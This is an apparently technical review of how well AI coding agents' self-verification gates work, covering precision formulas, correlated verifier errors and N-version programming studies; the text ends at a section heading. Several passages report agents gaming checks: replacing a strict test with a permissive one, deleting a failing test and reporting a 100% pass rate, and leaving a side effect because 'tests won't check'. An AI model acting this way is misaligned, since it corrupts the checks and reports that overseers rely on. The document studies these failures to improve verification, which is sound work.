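# Verifier independence and error propagation in AI agents that check their own outputs

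## What a verification gate does and when it fails

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a task, takes an action such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result, and repeats until it submits its work or runs out of budget. Coding agents write software this way and usually check their own work. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), runs tests on it, and submits it when the tests pass, often before any person has looked at it. How strongly a pass indicates that the patch is correct depends on where the tests came from and what they cover.

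Suppose the owners of an online shop open an issue asking that orders of €100 or more ship free. The agent reads this as "more than €100", codes the comparison that way, and writes a test in which an order of €150 ships free and an order of exactly €100 does not. The test passes and the agent submits the change. Customers with a €100 order now pay for shipping, and the repository holds a test that will fail when somebody corrects the mistake.

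The shop is invented, but such misreadings are common. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 runs of four open-weight models on real repository tasks, splitting the models' written reasoning into single claims that could be checked against the task and the code. At least 9.6% of the claims were false. The presence of false claims predicts little about whether a run will fail, since 96.7% of the successful runs contained them too, but 127 of the 188 wrong patches traced back to a false claim. In one run, the agent added a validation method to a group of settings and claimed that the program's loader would call it. The loader validates only top-level sections, so the program kept accepting settings it should have rejected. The models' claims about existing code were false more often (13.5%) than their claims about what the task required (5.5%).

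### The parts of a gate

A *generator* is the model or agent that produces a *candidate*, a complete output it could submit. A *verifier* is whatever judges the candidate. The verification step is a *gate* if the verdict decides whether the candidate is submitted. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reserves "gate" for deterministic program logic, such as a compiler or a test runner, and calls a model in the same position a judge. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) allows any verifier inside a gate. The wider sense is more useful here because the same arithmetic applies to every verifier.

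A verifier can reject a correct candidate or pass a wrong one. Its true-acceptance rate *t* is the share of correct candidates it passes, and its false-acceptance rate *f* is the share of wrong candidates it passes. A perfect verifier has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, and one that decides by coin toss has *t* = *f* = 0.5.

| Verifier | How it reaches a verdict | What it can share with the generator |
|---|---|---|
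| Self-review | The same model rereads its work in the same conversation | Model, context and reading of the task |
| Fresh copy | The same model judges the candidate without the earlier conversation | Model and training data |
| Another model | A different model judges the candidate | Parts of the training data |
| Self-written tests | The code runs; the agent chose the inputs and expected results | Reading of the task |
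| Outside tests | The code runs; developers or benchmark builders chose the expected results | Little, unless the agent saw the tests or trained on them |
| Proof checker | A program checks each step of a formal proof | The formal statement, if the generator wrote it |
| Person | Someone reads or tries the candidate | The agent's own account, if the person relies on it |

In practice the rows overlap. A test's *test oracle* is the part that specifies the correct result, and many agent-written tests barely have one. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the same 500 tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs and MiniMax M2 in 98.6%. In the five models that wrote enough files to compare, print statements outnumbered assertions, which fail when a condition does not hold.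 The model has to judge for itself whether a printed value is correct, so the test becomes self-review. Human review can also depend on the agent's tests. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that code owners who reviewed AI-written bug fixes had more confidence in a patch that came with a test reproducing the bug. That confidence is misplaced if the agent based both the patch and the test on the same misreading.

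A gate also needs a *stopping rule*, which determines when the agent submits, retries, repairs or gives up. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines two simple ones. Under "first pass", the agent submits as soon as a self-test passes, and under "twice passed", it waits until the tests have passed twice in a row on an unchanged patch. Afoud and Wu add a limit on rejections, after which the agent abstains and names the check it could not pass.

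### What a passing verdict is worth

Let the generator produce *N* candidates, of which a share *p* is correct. The gate receives *pN* correct candidates and passes *ptN* of them. It receives (1 − *p*)*N* wrong ones and passes (1 − *p*)*fN*. The precision of accepted outputs, that is, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, follows by dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances:

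precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* = 0.5, *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3 and there are 200 candidates, then 90 of the 100 correct ones pass, along with 30 of the 100 wrong ones. The agent submits 120 candidates and 90 of them are correct, so precision is 75%. These rates are plausible. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a *t* of about 0.90 and an *f* of just under 0.39 for ten agents working in a command line.

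Precision depends heavily on how often the generator is correct. The same gate yields 25% precision if one candidate in ten is correct and 96% if nine in ten are. Precision also depends more on *f* than on *t* in this range. Raising *t* from 0.9 to 1 increases precision from 75% to 77%, while halving *f* instead increases it to 86%.

Aksu expresses the same result in odds, the ratio of correct to wrong candidates. A gate multiplies the odds by *t*/*f*. In the example that factor is 3, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1. If *t* and *f* are equal, the factor is 1 and acceptance carries no information, even if the gate looks strict.

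If a second gate has the same rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first gate's, it passes 81 of the 90 correct candidates it receives and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Precision rises to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, but the second gate rejects nine correct candidates. In general, *k* independent gates with the same rates multiply the odds by (*t*/*f*)^*k*. If the second gate instead repeats the first gate's verdicts, it passes every candidate it receives, and precision stays at 75%.

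"Twice passed" comes close to this second case. If the agent reruns the same deterministic tests on the same patch, the second pass is certain after the first and adds no evidence that the patch is right. Yang and colleagues propose the rule to avoid further work, and it may well be sensible for that purpose.

### Three ways a passing check misleads

A false acceptance can happen because the code and the test share the same misreading, because the agent has optimized against a test it can see, or because the check never exercises the behaviour in question. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) separates these cases, each of which needs a different remedy.

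In a **shared misreading**, as in the shipping example, the agent misreads the specification and derives both the program and the tests from that misreading. The program and tests then agree with each other but not with the specification. This can happen without any pressure to cheat, and running more tests based on the same interpretation does not help. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that more executions sample more behaviour without verifying the expected outcomes.

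*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 239 cases in which an agent's checks touched every acceptance criterion and passed, but hidden tests failed. In 54.4% of them, the code had wrong logic or was based on a misread specification, and in another 24.3% it missed a case or was only partly implemented. In a sample of 60 stages, the specification stated the failed expectation outright in 34 and implied it in 12, and the starting code implied it in the rest, so unfair hidden tests do not explain the failures. Tests that the agent did not write can also lead it to misread the intended behaviour. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 encountered a bug in which a sidebar failed to update and concluded that the behaviour was intended, because the project's existing unit tests expected no update.

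**Optimizing against a visible test.** When passing a test ends the task, the test works as a reward. Many more programs pass a handful of tests than meet the specification, and nothing in the loop favours the ones that meet it. Sion and April measure the result as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests from the same specification. An agent can also change the test instead of the program. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a strict check with one that any non-null, non-zero value passes. In another case, after several failed repairs, the agent deleted the test case it couldn't fix and reported a 100% pass rate on the rest.

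In milder cases, the model does not alter the tests. One model in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* knowingly left a side effect in its code on the grounds that "tests won't check", and its patch passed the benchmark's tests.

**Behaviour that no check exercises.** The test may be right and the agent honest, but the fault is in behaviour the test doesn't cover. *SWE-Next* (2026) reports a run in which the agent found the right file, wrote and ran a script to reproduce the bug, reran the tests and submitted a plausible patch that still failed one of six expected tests. Sometimes the relevant rule appears nowhere in the repository. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) notes that a clean patch can then pass every check and still break company policy. A check can also exercise nothing at all. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found an outdated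 instruction that led agents to run a test command which executed no tests and appeared to succeed.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tried to measure how far this is a failure to notice. They collected 212 pairs of real code changes in which the second change repaired a defect that the first had introduced, and gave agents only the first task. Five models resolved that task and also avoided the defect in 19.91% of cases. When the task description named the defect, the same models fixed it in 91.23% of cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the lower figure also requires success on the original task, which the models managed about 75% of the time. Most of the gap remains after allowing for this, which suggests that the models fail to recognize the defect rather than lack the skill to fix it.

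A built-in review step after the patch uncovered some hidden defects but also broke a good deal of working code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of cases with both task and defect handled rose from 18.40% to 24.06%, while success on the original task fell from 84.43% to 69.81%.

In their own experiment, where a strong model worked from precise specifications, Sion and April found only unexercised behaviour. The model's programs were all correct, but its tests did not cover everything the specifications required. In a payment service, for instance, the model tied the key that prevents double payment to the user, as specified, but never tested this. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the key to the session instead, all of the model's own tests still passed. Because none of the model's programs were wrong, the experiment cannot show whether the other two failures are rare with strong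 models or just absent from small, well-specified tasks.

### Structural and statistical independence

The obvious response is to use a separate verifier, which can be independent in two senses. *Structural independence* means separating the generator and verifier in context, information, model or authority, and inspecting the system's setup is enough to establish it. *Statistical independence* means that the verifier is no more likely to miss an error where the generator is more likely to make one. Showing this requires data on actual mistakes.

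The value of *f* depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Say a verifier misses 10% of coding slips and 50% of misread requirements. If the generator's errors divide evenly between the two, *f* = 0.3, as in the example above. If 90% of the generator's errors are misread requirements, *f* rises to 0.46 and precision falls from 75% to 66%, even though the verifier has not changed. The generator and verifier now have a *shared blind spot*, a kind of error that the generator tends to make and the verifier tends to miss. A rate measured on one model's mistakes may therefore not carry over to another's. For two gates, the corresponding requirement is that passing one does not make a wrong candidate more likely to pass the other. Formal models express departures from this requirement as a verdict correlation, ρ.

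Structurally separating a verifier from the generator can help make their errors statistically independent, but doesn't guarantee it. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. Similarly, two copies of a model share training data even if they share no conversation. Conversely, a proof checker can run inside the generator's own loop without repeating the generator's reasoning errors.

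There are also different kinds of structural separation, and one can't replace another. Wu and colleagues give the example of withholding tests until the agent has chosen its patch. This stops the agent from optimizing against the tests, but if the same model wrote them, they may repeat its misreading of the task, and if they are public, the model may have seen them in training. Wu and colleagues therefore object to grouping these kinds under the single label "independent validation".

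### Why checking can be easier than producing

A verifier is of little use if judging a candidate takes as much ability as producing one, but judging often takes less. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factoring, where multiplying two proposed factors is much easier than finding them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the example of a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A proposed route is easy to check step by step, but finding one is hard in general unless P = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists think is false.

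With an exact verifier, one can always build a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap between generation and verification to the amount of search required. With an approximate judge, the same procedure raises expected quality but guarantees nothing about the output it selects.

The advantage shrinks or reverses in several situations. When many answers are acceptable, the generator needs to produce only one of them, but the verifier has to judge whatever answer it receives. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of pairs of graphs that differ in structure. Writing down one such pair is much easier than deciding whether two arbitrary graphs differ. Factual recall is a disputed case. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an evaluation that found no gap on a set of factual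 questions, but does not accept that the gap is absent there.

The case most relevant to agents is one where a candidate has no short certificate of correctness, so the verifier has to solve the problem again. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Models that solved problems better generally judged them better, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. Stronger generators made errors that were harder to catch, so *f* rose as the generators improved. The models tested are now old, and the rates will be different for current ones.

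Verifying a software patch is only partly easier than writing one. Running a test takes little compute and gives an exact result, but deciding what the test should expect requires the same reading of the issue as writing the patch, so the verifier has no advantage there. This makes good tests hard to write. In Lu, Wang and colleagues' *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the best system reproduced the reported bug on 59.29% of tasks, but met the full standard, which also includes passing correct patches and rejecting wrong ones, on only 9.21%.

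## Mathematical models of errors shared by generator and verifier

Engineers were studying shared errors in software decades before language models could write code. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions all run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority result. With three versions, one can fail without affecting the output as long as the other two are right. The idea dates from 1978, but its cost long confined it to safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls and railway signals. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap.

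How much the extra versions help depends on how often they fail on the same input. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail on one input in a million. Some advocates also wanted to use agreement as a test oracle by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever they agreed. An agent that checks its patch against its own tests relies on much the same assumption, with the tests serving as a partial second version of the program.

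### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), directly tested the independence assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers had rewritten the specification to address ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set could have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

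The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 student programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their observed rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

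About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. The shared faults spanned both universities, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests may catch one-off mistakes but miss the shared ones.

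The experiment covered a single application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Proponents of N-version programming attacked its conclusion, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had never claimed that extra versions are useless. In their data, systems of three versions with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). Some of these systems were still less reliable than some of the single programs.

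### Difficulty as a common cause

Programs can fail together even if their authors share nothing except the problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this from a simple model. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input *x*. Two programmers who work independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

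P(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ(x))

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Somebody picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because the two coins always share conditions.

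The gap is small here because the conditions hardly matter, but in software they matter a great deal, since most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review gives an invented example in which every version handles 99% of inputs correctly and all failures come from the other 1%. A random version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but in the example both fail 0.37% of the time, about a hundred times as often. One version's failure is strong evidence that the input is hard, and in this example it raises the second version's chance of failing from 0.58% to 64%.

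High reliability is not evidence of independence. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that each fail on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would need five versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion if the versions failed independently, but seventeen in their model. Adding versions can even make the vote less reliable. If more than half of all programmers would get a certain input wrong, the majority vote will probably be wrong too, and adding versions makes that more likely.

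Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the model to versions developed by different methods, for instance in different programming languages. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(x)] · E[θ_B(x)] + Cov(θ_A(x), θ_B(x))

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B too. It is negative if inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, in which case joint failures are rarer than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative value in a real application. They also warn against choosing a second method just because it is different. If B is much worse than A overall, a pair with one version from each method can fail together more often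 than a pair made with A alone.

### From program versions to gates

The same formula applies if the second "version" is a verifier. Let *p*(x) be the chance that the generator is correct on task *x*, and *f*(x) the chance that the verifier passes a wrong candidate for that task. If nothing else links their errors, then

P(wrong and accepted) = E[1 − *p*(x)] · E[*f*(x)] + Cov(1 − *p*(x), *f*(x))

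Suppose two types of task are equally common. The generator is wrong on 10% of the first type and 50% of the second, so its overall error rate is 30%. The table compares three verifiers whose miss rates all average 30% across the two types. The last column assumes that each verifier passes 90% of correct candidates.

| Miss rate on first / second type | Wrong and accepted, share of all candidates | *f* among this generator's errors | Precision |
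|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 50% (same weak type) | 13% | 0.43 | 83% |
| 30% / 30% (no relation) | 9% | 0.30 | 88% |
| 50% / 10% (opposite weak type) | 5% | 0.17 | 93% |

In a test with equal numbers of wrong candidates of each type, these verifiers would all have the same *f*. On the generator's own mistakes, five-sixths of which are of the second type, *f* ranges from 0.17 to 0.43. An *f* measured on the generator's own errors already includes the effect of the covariance, so the precision formula for a single gate needs no correction. If *f* was measured on planted bugs or another model's mistakes, it can be much too high or much too low.

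The formula covers only the dependence that comes from the task. Whether the verifier fails may also depend on the particular mistake the generator made. In the free-shipping example, a different agent might have read the issue correctly and written a test that exposes the bug. This dependence adds to the joint failure rate even if all tasks are equally hard.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to checking, and compares using one fault-finding method twice with using two methods once each. If method A misses fault *i* with probability θ_A(i), applying it twice misses the fault with probability θ_A(i)². Repeating a method therefore always leaves at least as many faults as independence predicts, and more if some faults are harder for it to find than others. Two different methods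 can do better than independence predicts if each is good at finding what the other misses. If two applications of A are as effective as two of B, one application of each is always at least as effective as two of either.

They illustrated this with data from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students read through the code and 36 others ran functional tests, looking for eight planted faults in each of two programs. In the second program, readers missed one fault 15% of the time while testers missed it 94% of the time. Another fault got past 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. The estimated share of this program's faults that would go unnoticed was 25.3% after two readings, 32.9% after two rounds of testing and 17.9% after one of each. If reading and testing had been independent, the last figure would have been 21.7%. In the first program the covariance was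 slightly positive, and one of each left 19.9% of faults unnoticed, compared with 19.4% under independence. This was still a smaller share than either method left when used twice. Because each program had only eight faults, the figures are more useful for illustrating the model than for measuring reading and testing in general.

### The Odds Law and its assumption

So far there has been one generator and one verifier, or two checks in a row. Aksu's Odds Law makes a claim about any number of gates, and it is an optimistic one. Each gate multiplies the odds of correctness by *t*/*f*, so the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount, ln(*t*/*f*), at every gate. To bring the share of wrong outputs among accepted ones down to δ therefore takes

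*k* ≥ [ln((1 − δ)/δ) + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)] / ln(*t*/*f*)

gates. Since the target enters only through its logarithm, very high reliability looks cheap. In Aksu's example, the generator is right 55% of the time and each gate has *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. One gate raises precision to 83%, two raise it to 95%, and five raise it to 99.92%. There is a cost in rejected work, because five such gates pass only about a third of the correct candidates (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the generator has to make replacements.

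If *t* is smaller than *f*, the verdicts are still informative once "accept" and "reject" are swapped. Under independence, verification is therefore useless only when *t*/*f* = 1.

All this assumes that the gates' errors are independent. Aksu proves that the law must eventually fail as more gates reread the same evidence, because their combined decision can be no better than the best single decision possible from that evidence.

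He also calculates how correlation affects majority voting. With a pairwise correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote share of even a thousand voters varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. He leaves open the theory for a series of partly correlated gates.

### Partially correlated gates

Han (2026) supplied such a theory a few weeks later in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. A cascade here is a series of gates that a candidate must pass in turn. In the central step, which resembles Eckhardt and Lee's, Han gives each wrong candidate its own false-acceptance rate *f*, the chance that a check will pass it, instead of using one rate for all errors. *f* may be close to 0 for a syntax error and close to 1 for a plausible misreading of the task. The checks are independent given the candidate, so a wrong candidate passes *k* of them with probability *f*^*k*.

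For now, let every correct candidate pass (*t* = 1). Then a share *p* of all candidates is correct and gets through, and a share (1 − *p*)E[*f*^*k*] is wrong and gets through. Dividing as before gives

precision after *k* gates = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)E[*f*^*k*])

The Odds Law corresponds to replacing the average of *f*^*k* with the *k*-th power of the average *f*. The two are equal for one gate, but for two or more the average of *f*^*k* is larger unless all errors have the same *f*. For *k* = 2, the difference is the variance of *f*, the same extra term as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

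If 100 candidates are wrong, 50 with *f* = 0.1 and 50 with *f* = 0.5, the first gate passes 5 of the former and 25 of the latter. The total of 30 matches the average *f* of 0.3. Because 25 of those errors have *f* = 0.5, the second gate passes 13 of the 30, compared with 9 under independence. The third passes about 6, compared with fewer than 3 under independence. Nearly all the remaining errors then have *f* = 0.5, so each further gate removes only about half of them.

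Each gate thus changes the mixture of errors that reaches the next one. The errors that survive are the ones the verifier is most likely to pass, so each later gate provides less evidence than the one before. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing leaves the common faults behind, which is the same kind of selection. This selection doesn't occur in a one-off vote, where every voter judges the same candidate whatever the others decide.

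**How fast errors disappear.** In the example with two kinds of error, the number of survivors still falls exponentially in the end, by half at each gate. If some errors have an *f* arbitrarily close to 1, it falls more slowly. Han describes the spread of *f* with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average *f* is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A small *b* means that many errors lie close to *f* = 1. The verdict correlation, that is, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong candidate, is

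ρ = Var(*f*) / (E[*f*](1 − E[*f*])) = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1)

where the first equation holds for any distribution and the second for the beta. At ρ = 0 all errors have the same *f* and the Odds Law holds. At ρ = 1 the verifier either always catches an error or never does.

With this distribution, gate number *j* + 1 passes a share (*a* + *j*)/(*a* + *b* + *j*) of the wrong candidates that reach it, and this share approaches 1 as *j* grows. For large *k*, the number of errors that survive *k* gates falls in proportion to *k*^−*b*. An error needs an *f* of roughly 1 − 1/*k* or higher to have a good chance of passing *k* gates, and the share of errors in that range shrinks only as a power of *k*. Each doubling of the number of gates therefore divides the number of surviving errors by a fixed factor, whereas in an exponential decline every additional gate would do so.

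Han calculates a case with *p* = 0.5, an average *f* of 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, which gives *a* = 0.7 and *b* ≈ 1.63. The formula for a single gate gives the second column of the table.

| Gates | Share of remaining errors that the last gate passes | Precision if independent | Precision with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
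| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five gates, about 1 accepted output in 400 is wrong if errors are independent, compared with about 1 in 21 under the correlated model. The gates are still worth having, since they raise precision from 50% to 95%. But someone who measured the first gate and extrapolated as if errors were independent would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 20 after five gates and about 3,000 after ten.

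**Errors that no gate catches.** The beta distribution still lets precision approach 100% eventually. It can't if the verifier never catches a certain share *s* of the generator's errors. However many gates there are, those errors pass, and precision stays below

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

If half the candidates are correct and a tenth of the errors are undetectable, the ceiling is 91%. All the gates together can multiply the odds by at most 1/*s*, which is 10 here. Adding more gates of the same kind doesn't raise the ceiling, but a better generator with *p* = 0.9 raises it to 99% if *s* stays the same. A different kind of verifier also raises it if it catches some of the errors the first one always misses.

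A deterministic test suite is an extreme case because *f* is either 0 or 1 for each wrong candidate. It follows that ρ = 1 and *s* equals the average *f*, so the first run already reaches the ceiling.

### When more gates lower precision

Real verifiers also reject correct work, and some correct candidates are more at risk than others, such as valid code in an unusual style. Han therefore gives each correct candidate its own *t*, so that

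precision after *k* gates = *p*E[*t*^*k*] / (*p*E[*t*^*k*] + (1 − *p*)E[*f*^*k*])

Adding a gate raises precision only if the gate passes correct candidates more often than wrong ones among those that passed every earlier gate. If a gate passes correct candidates more often than wrong ones across all candidates, it is guaranteed to raise precision only when it is the first gate.

Han keeps the same distribution of *f* as before and lets *t* vary around an average of 0.67. One gate gives a precision of 69.0%, and five give 78.7%. At the fifth gate, 75.0% of the remaining correct candidates pass and 74.2% of the wrong ones. At the sixth, the wrong ones pass slightly more often, and precision begins to fall. After 20 gates it is 62.3%, lower than after one, while the independence formula gives practically 100%.

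After many gates, precision depends on the candidates that almost always pass. If near-certain passes are rarer among correct candidates than among wrong ones, enough gates will drive precision towards zero, whatever the average pass rates are. With beta distributions for both, this happens when the *b* of the correct candidates is larger than the *b* of the wrong ones. Precision eventually falls towards zero even if the verifier passes every correct candidate at the same high rate. Suppose that rate is 0.9 and *f* is spread as in the table above. The fifteenth gate also passes 90% of the remaining errors, and every gate after that lowers precision. Few systems use so many gates, but with a worse verifier precision starts to fall after fewer gates, as in Han's example.

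If each retry is a fresh draw from the same generator, the first candidate to pass all the gates is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first attempt. The formula therefore does not support Han's suggestion that retrying after a rejection avoids this problem because rejecting a correct answer then adds time instead of lowering precision.

### Estimating the correlation

ρ is fairly easy to measure. One collects wrong outputs from the generator in question, which requires tasks with known answers, and runs the verifier on each of them twice. Say there are 1,000 wrong outputs and the verifier accepts 30% of them on average. If it accepts 153 of them both times, where independence predicts 90, then

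ρ = (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3

The errors must come from the generator itself, because a test set taken from elsewhere can give the wrong distribution of *f*. Han proposes adding gates if ρ is small and spending the money on a different kind of verifier if it is large.

With *R* verdicts on each output, one can estimate the averages of *f*, *f*² and so on up to *f*^*R*, which gives the precision for up to *R* gates without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of *f*. Estimating the precision for more than *R* gates requires assuming a shape. Han's main method fits a beta distribution to the counts of acceptances. *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software* (Nicola and Goyal, 1990) had already proposed the resulting "beta-binomial" model for program versions that fail together.

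The ceiling is much harder to estimate, because estimating it requires telling errors that always pass from errors that nearly always pass. Han compares two invented verifiers. For the first, a tenth of the errors have *f* = 1, which limits precision to 91%. For the second, those errors have *f* = 0.97 instead, and precision can approach 100%. An error with *f* = 0.97 passes five checks in a row 86% of the time, so five verdicts per error barely distinguish the two verifiers. It passes 50 checks in a row only 22% of the time, which makes the difference plain. In general, *R* verdicts per error are too few to separate *f* = 1 from values within about 1/*R* of it.

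Knowing the average *f* and ρ isn't enough to predict precision with more than two gates. Suppose both are again 0.3, but 11.4% of the errors always pass and the rest pass 21% of the time. Two gates still give a precision of 86.7%, as in the table, but five give 89.7% instead of 95.3%, and adding more never raises it to 90%. A team that had measured only two verdicts per error could not tell these two cases apart.

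Han tested the estimators on 4,000 simulated candidates. With a true ρ of 0.30, two verdicts per candidate gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave estimates very close to the true value. A model fitted to eight verdicts predicted a precision of 95.4% after five gates, when the true value was 95.3%. This confirms that the estimators recover the true values closely when the data follow the model. Han had no measurements from a real generator and verifier, so the test does not show whether real verifiers follow it.

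### Repeated self-critique as information

A model that reviews its own answer several times is a cascade of nearly identical gates. Andrew Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, analyses this case in terms of information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *T* record whether the candidate *G* is correct, let *S* be the reviewer's score, and let *Z* stand for the blind spots that generator and reviewer share. Suppose that, once *G* and *Z* are fixed, the score has no further connection with correctness. Then

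I(*T*; *S* | *G*) ≤ I(*T*; *Z* | *G*)

The score, or any number of reviews taken together, can add no more information about correctness than the blind-spot variable *Z* contains. If *Z* contains no information about correctness beyond what is visible in the candidate, the reviews add none.

Brilliant also calculates how much evidence a lenient reviewer's approval provides. If the reviewer accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. That is 0.014 bits of evidence, where one bit would double the odds.

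Repeated reviews can make a system overconfident if it counts each approval as new evidence. Suppose the generator is right half the time, and a reviewer that approves every correct answer (*t* = 1) and 30% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.3) approves an answer five times. A system that treats the approvals as independent would calculate a 99.8% probability that the answer is correct. If the later reviews only repeat the first verdict, the actual probability is 77%.

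The theorem limits the total information from repeated reviews to what *Z* contains, but one noisy review may reveal only part of that, so further reviews can add information. In Han's example, a second check with ρ = 0.3 raises precision from 76.9% to 86.7%. Brilliant's conclusion that repeated acceptances contain no more information than a single one therefore doesn't hold in general. It holds only if the verdicts are copies of each other. The bound is also hard to use for measurement because nobody observes *Z* directly, and if *Z* contained everything relevant to correctness, the limit would be too loose to constrain anything.

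The theorem's limit no longer applies when a compiler, a test run or a proof checker brings in information that is in neither the candidate nor the shared blind spots. Brilliant expects a fresh copy of the same model to help too, because it starts without the reasoning that led to the error. The theorem allows for this effect but does not determine its size, since the copy still has the same training.

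### What the models leave out

Han's theory uses one number per candidate to represent everything the gates have in common. This suits repeated calls to one verifier, but a real pipeline may contain a compiler, a test suite and a model acting as reviewer, each of which may miss different errors. For such a pipeline, the theory needs a separate *f* for each gate and a description of how these vary together. Han acknowledges that the theory's assumptions fail for pipelines that follow its main advice, which is to use different kinds of verifier. Eckhardt and Lee raised a related doubt in 1985 about whether a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together on different inputs.

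The older models describe averages over all the programs that might have been written, but a particular pair can be much better or worse than the average. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the difficulty functions are practically impossible to know for a new project, because estimating them would take many independent versions of the same program. Language models make this estimation somewhat easier, since one model can produce hundreds of attempts at a task. Those attempts would show what is difficult for that model, which may differ from what is difficult for another.

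None of these formulas distinguishes a harmless error from a disastrous one. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in their paper on fault-finding, weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail, because a method that finds many faults may do little for reliability if those faults rarely cause failures. But the weights don't reflect how much damage a failure does.

The models are also static, although Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the older ones to programs that change as testing removes faults. In Han's model, each candidate has a fixed *f* and either passes or fails. An agent that sees why a check failed and revises its patch until the check passes is selecting for candidates with a high *f*, sometimes without improving them. The false-acceptance rate then depends on how long the agent has been trying, and a rate measured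 on first attempts will be too low.

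## Mathematical models of retrying, repeated checking and stopping

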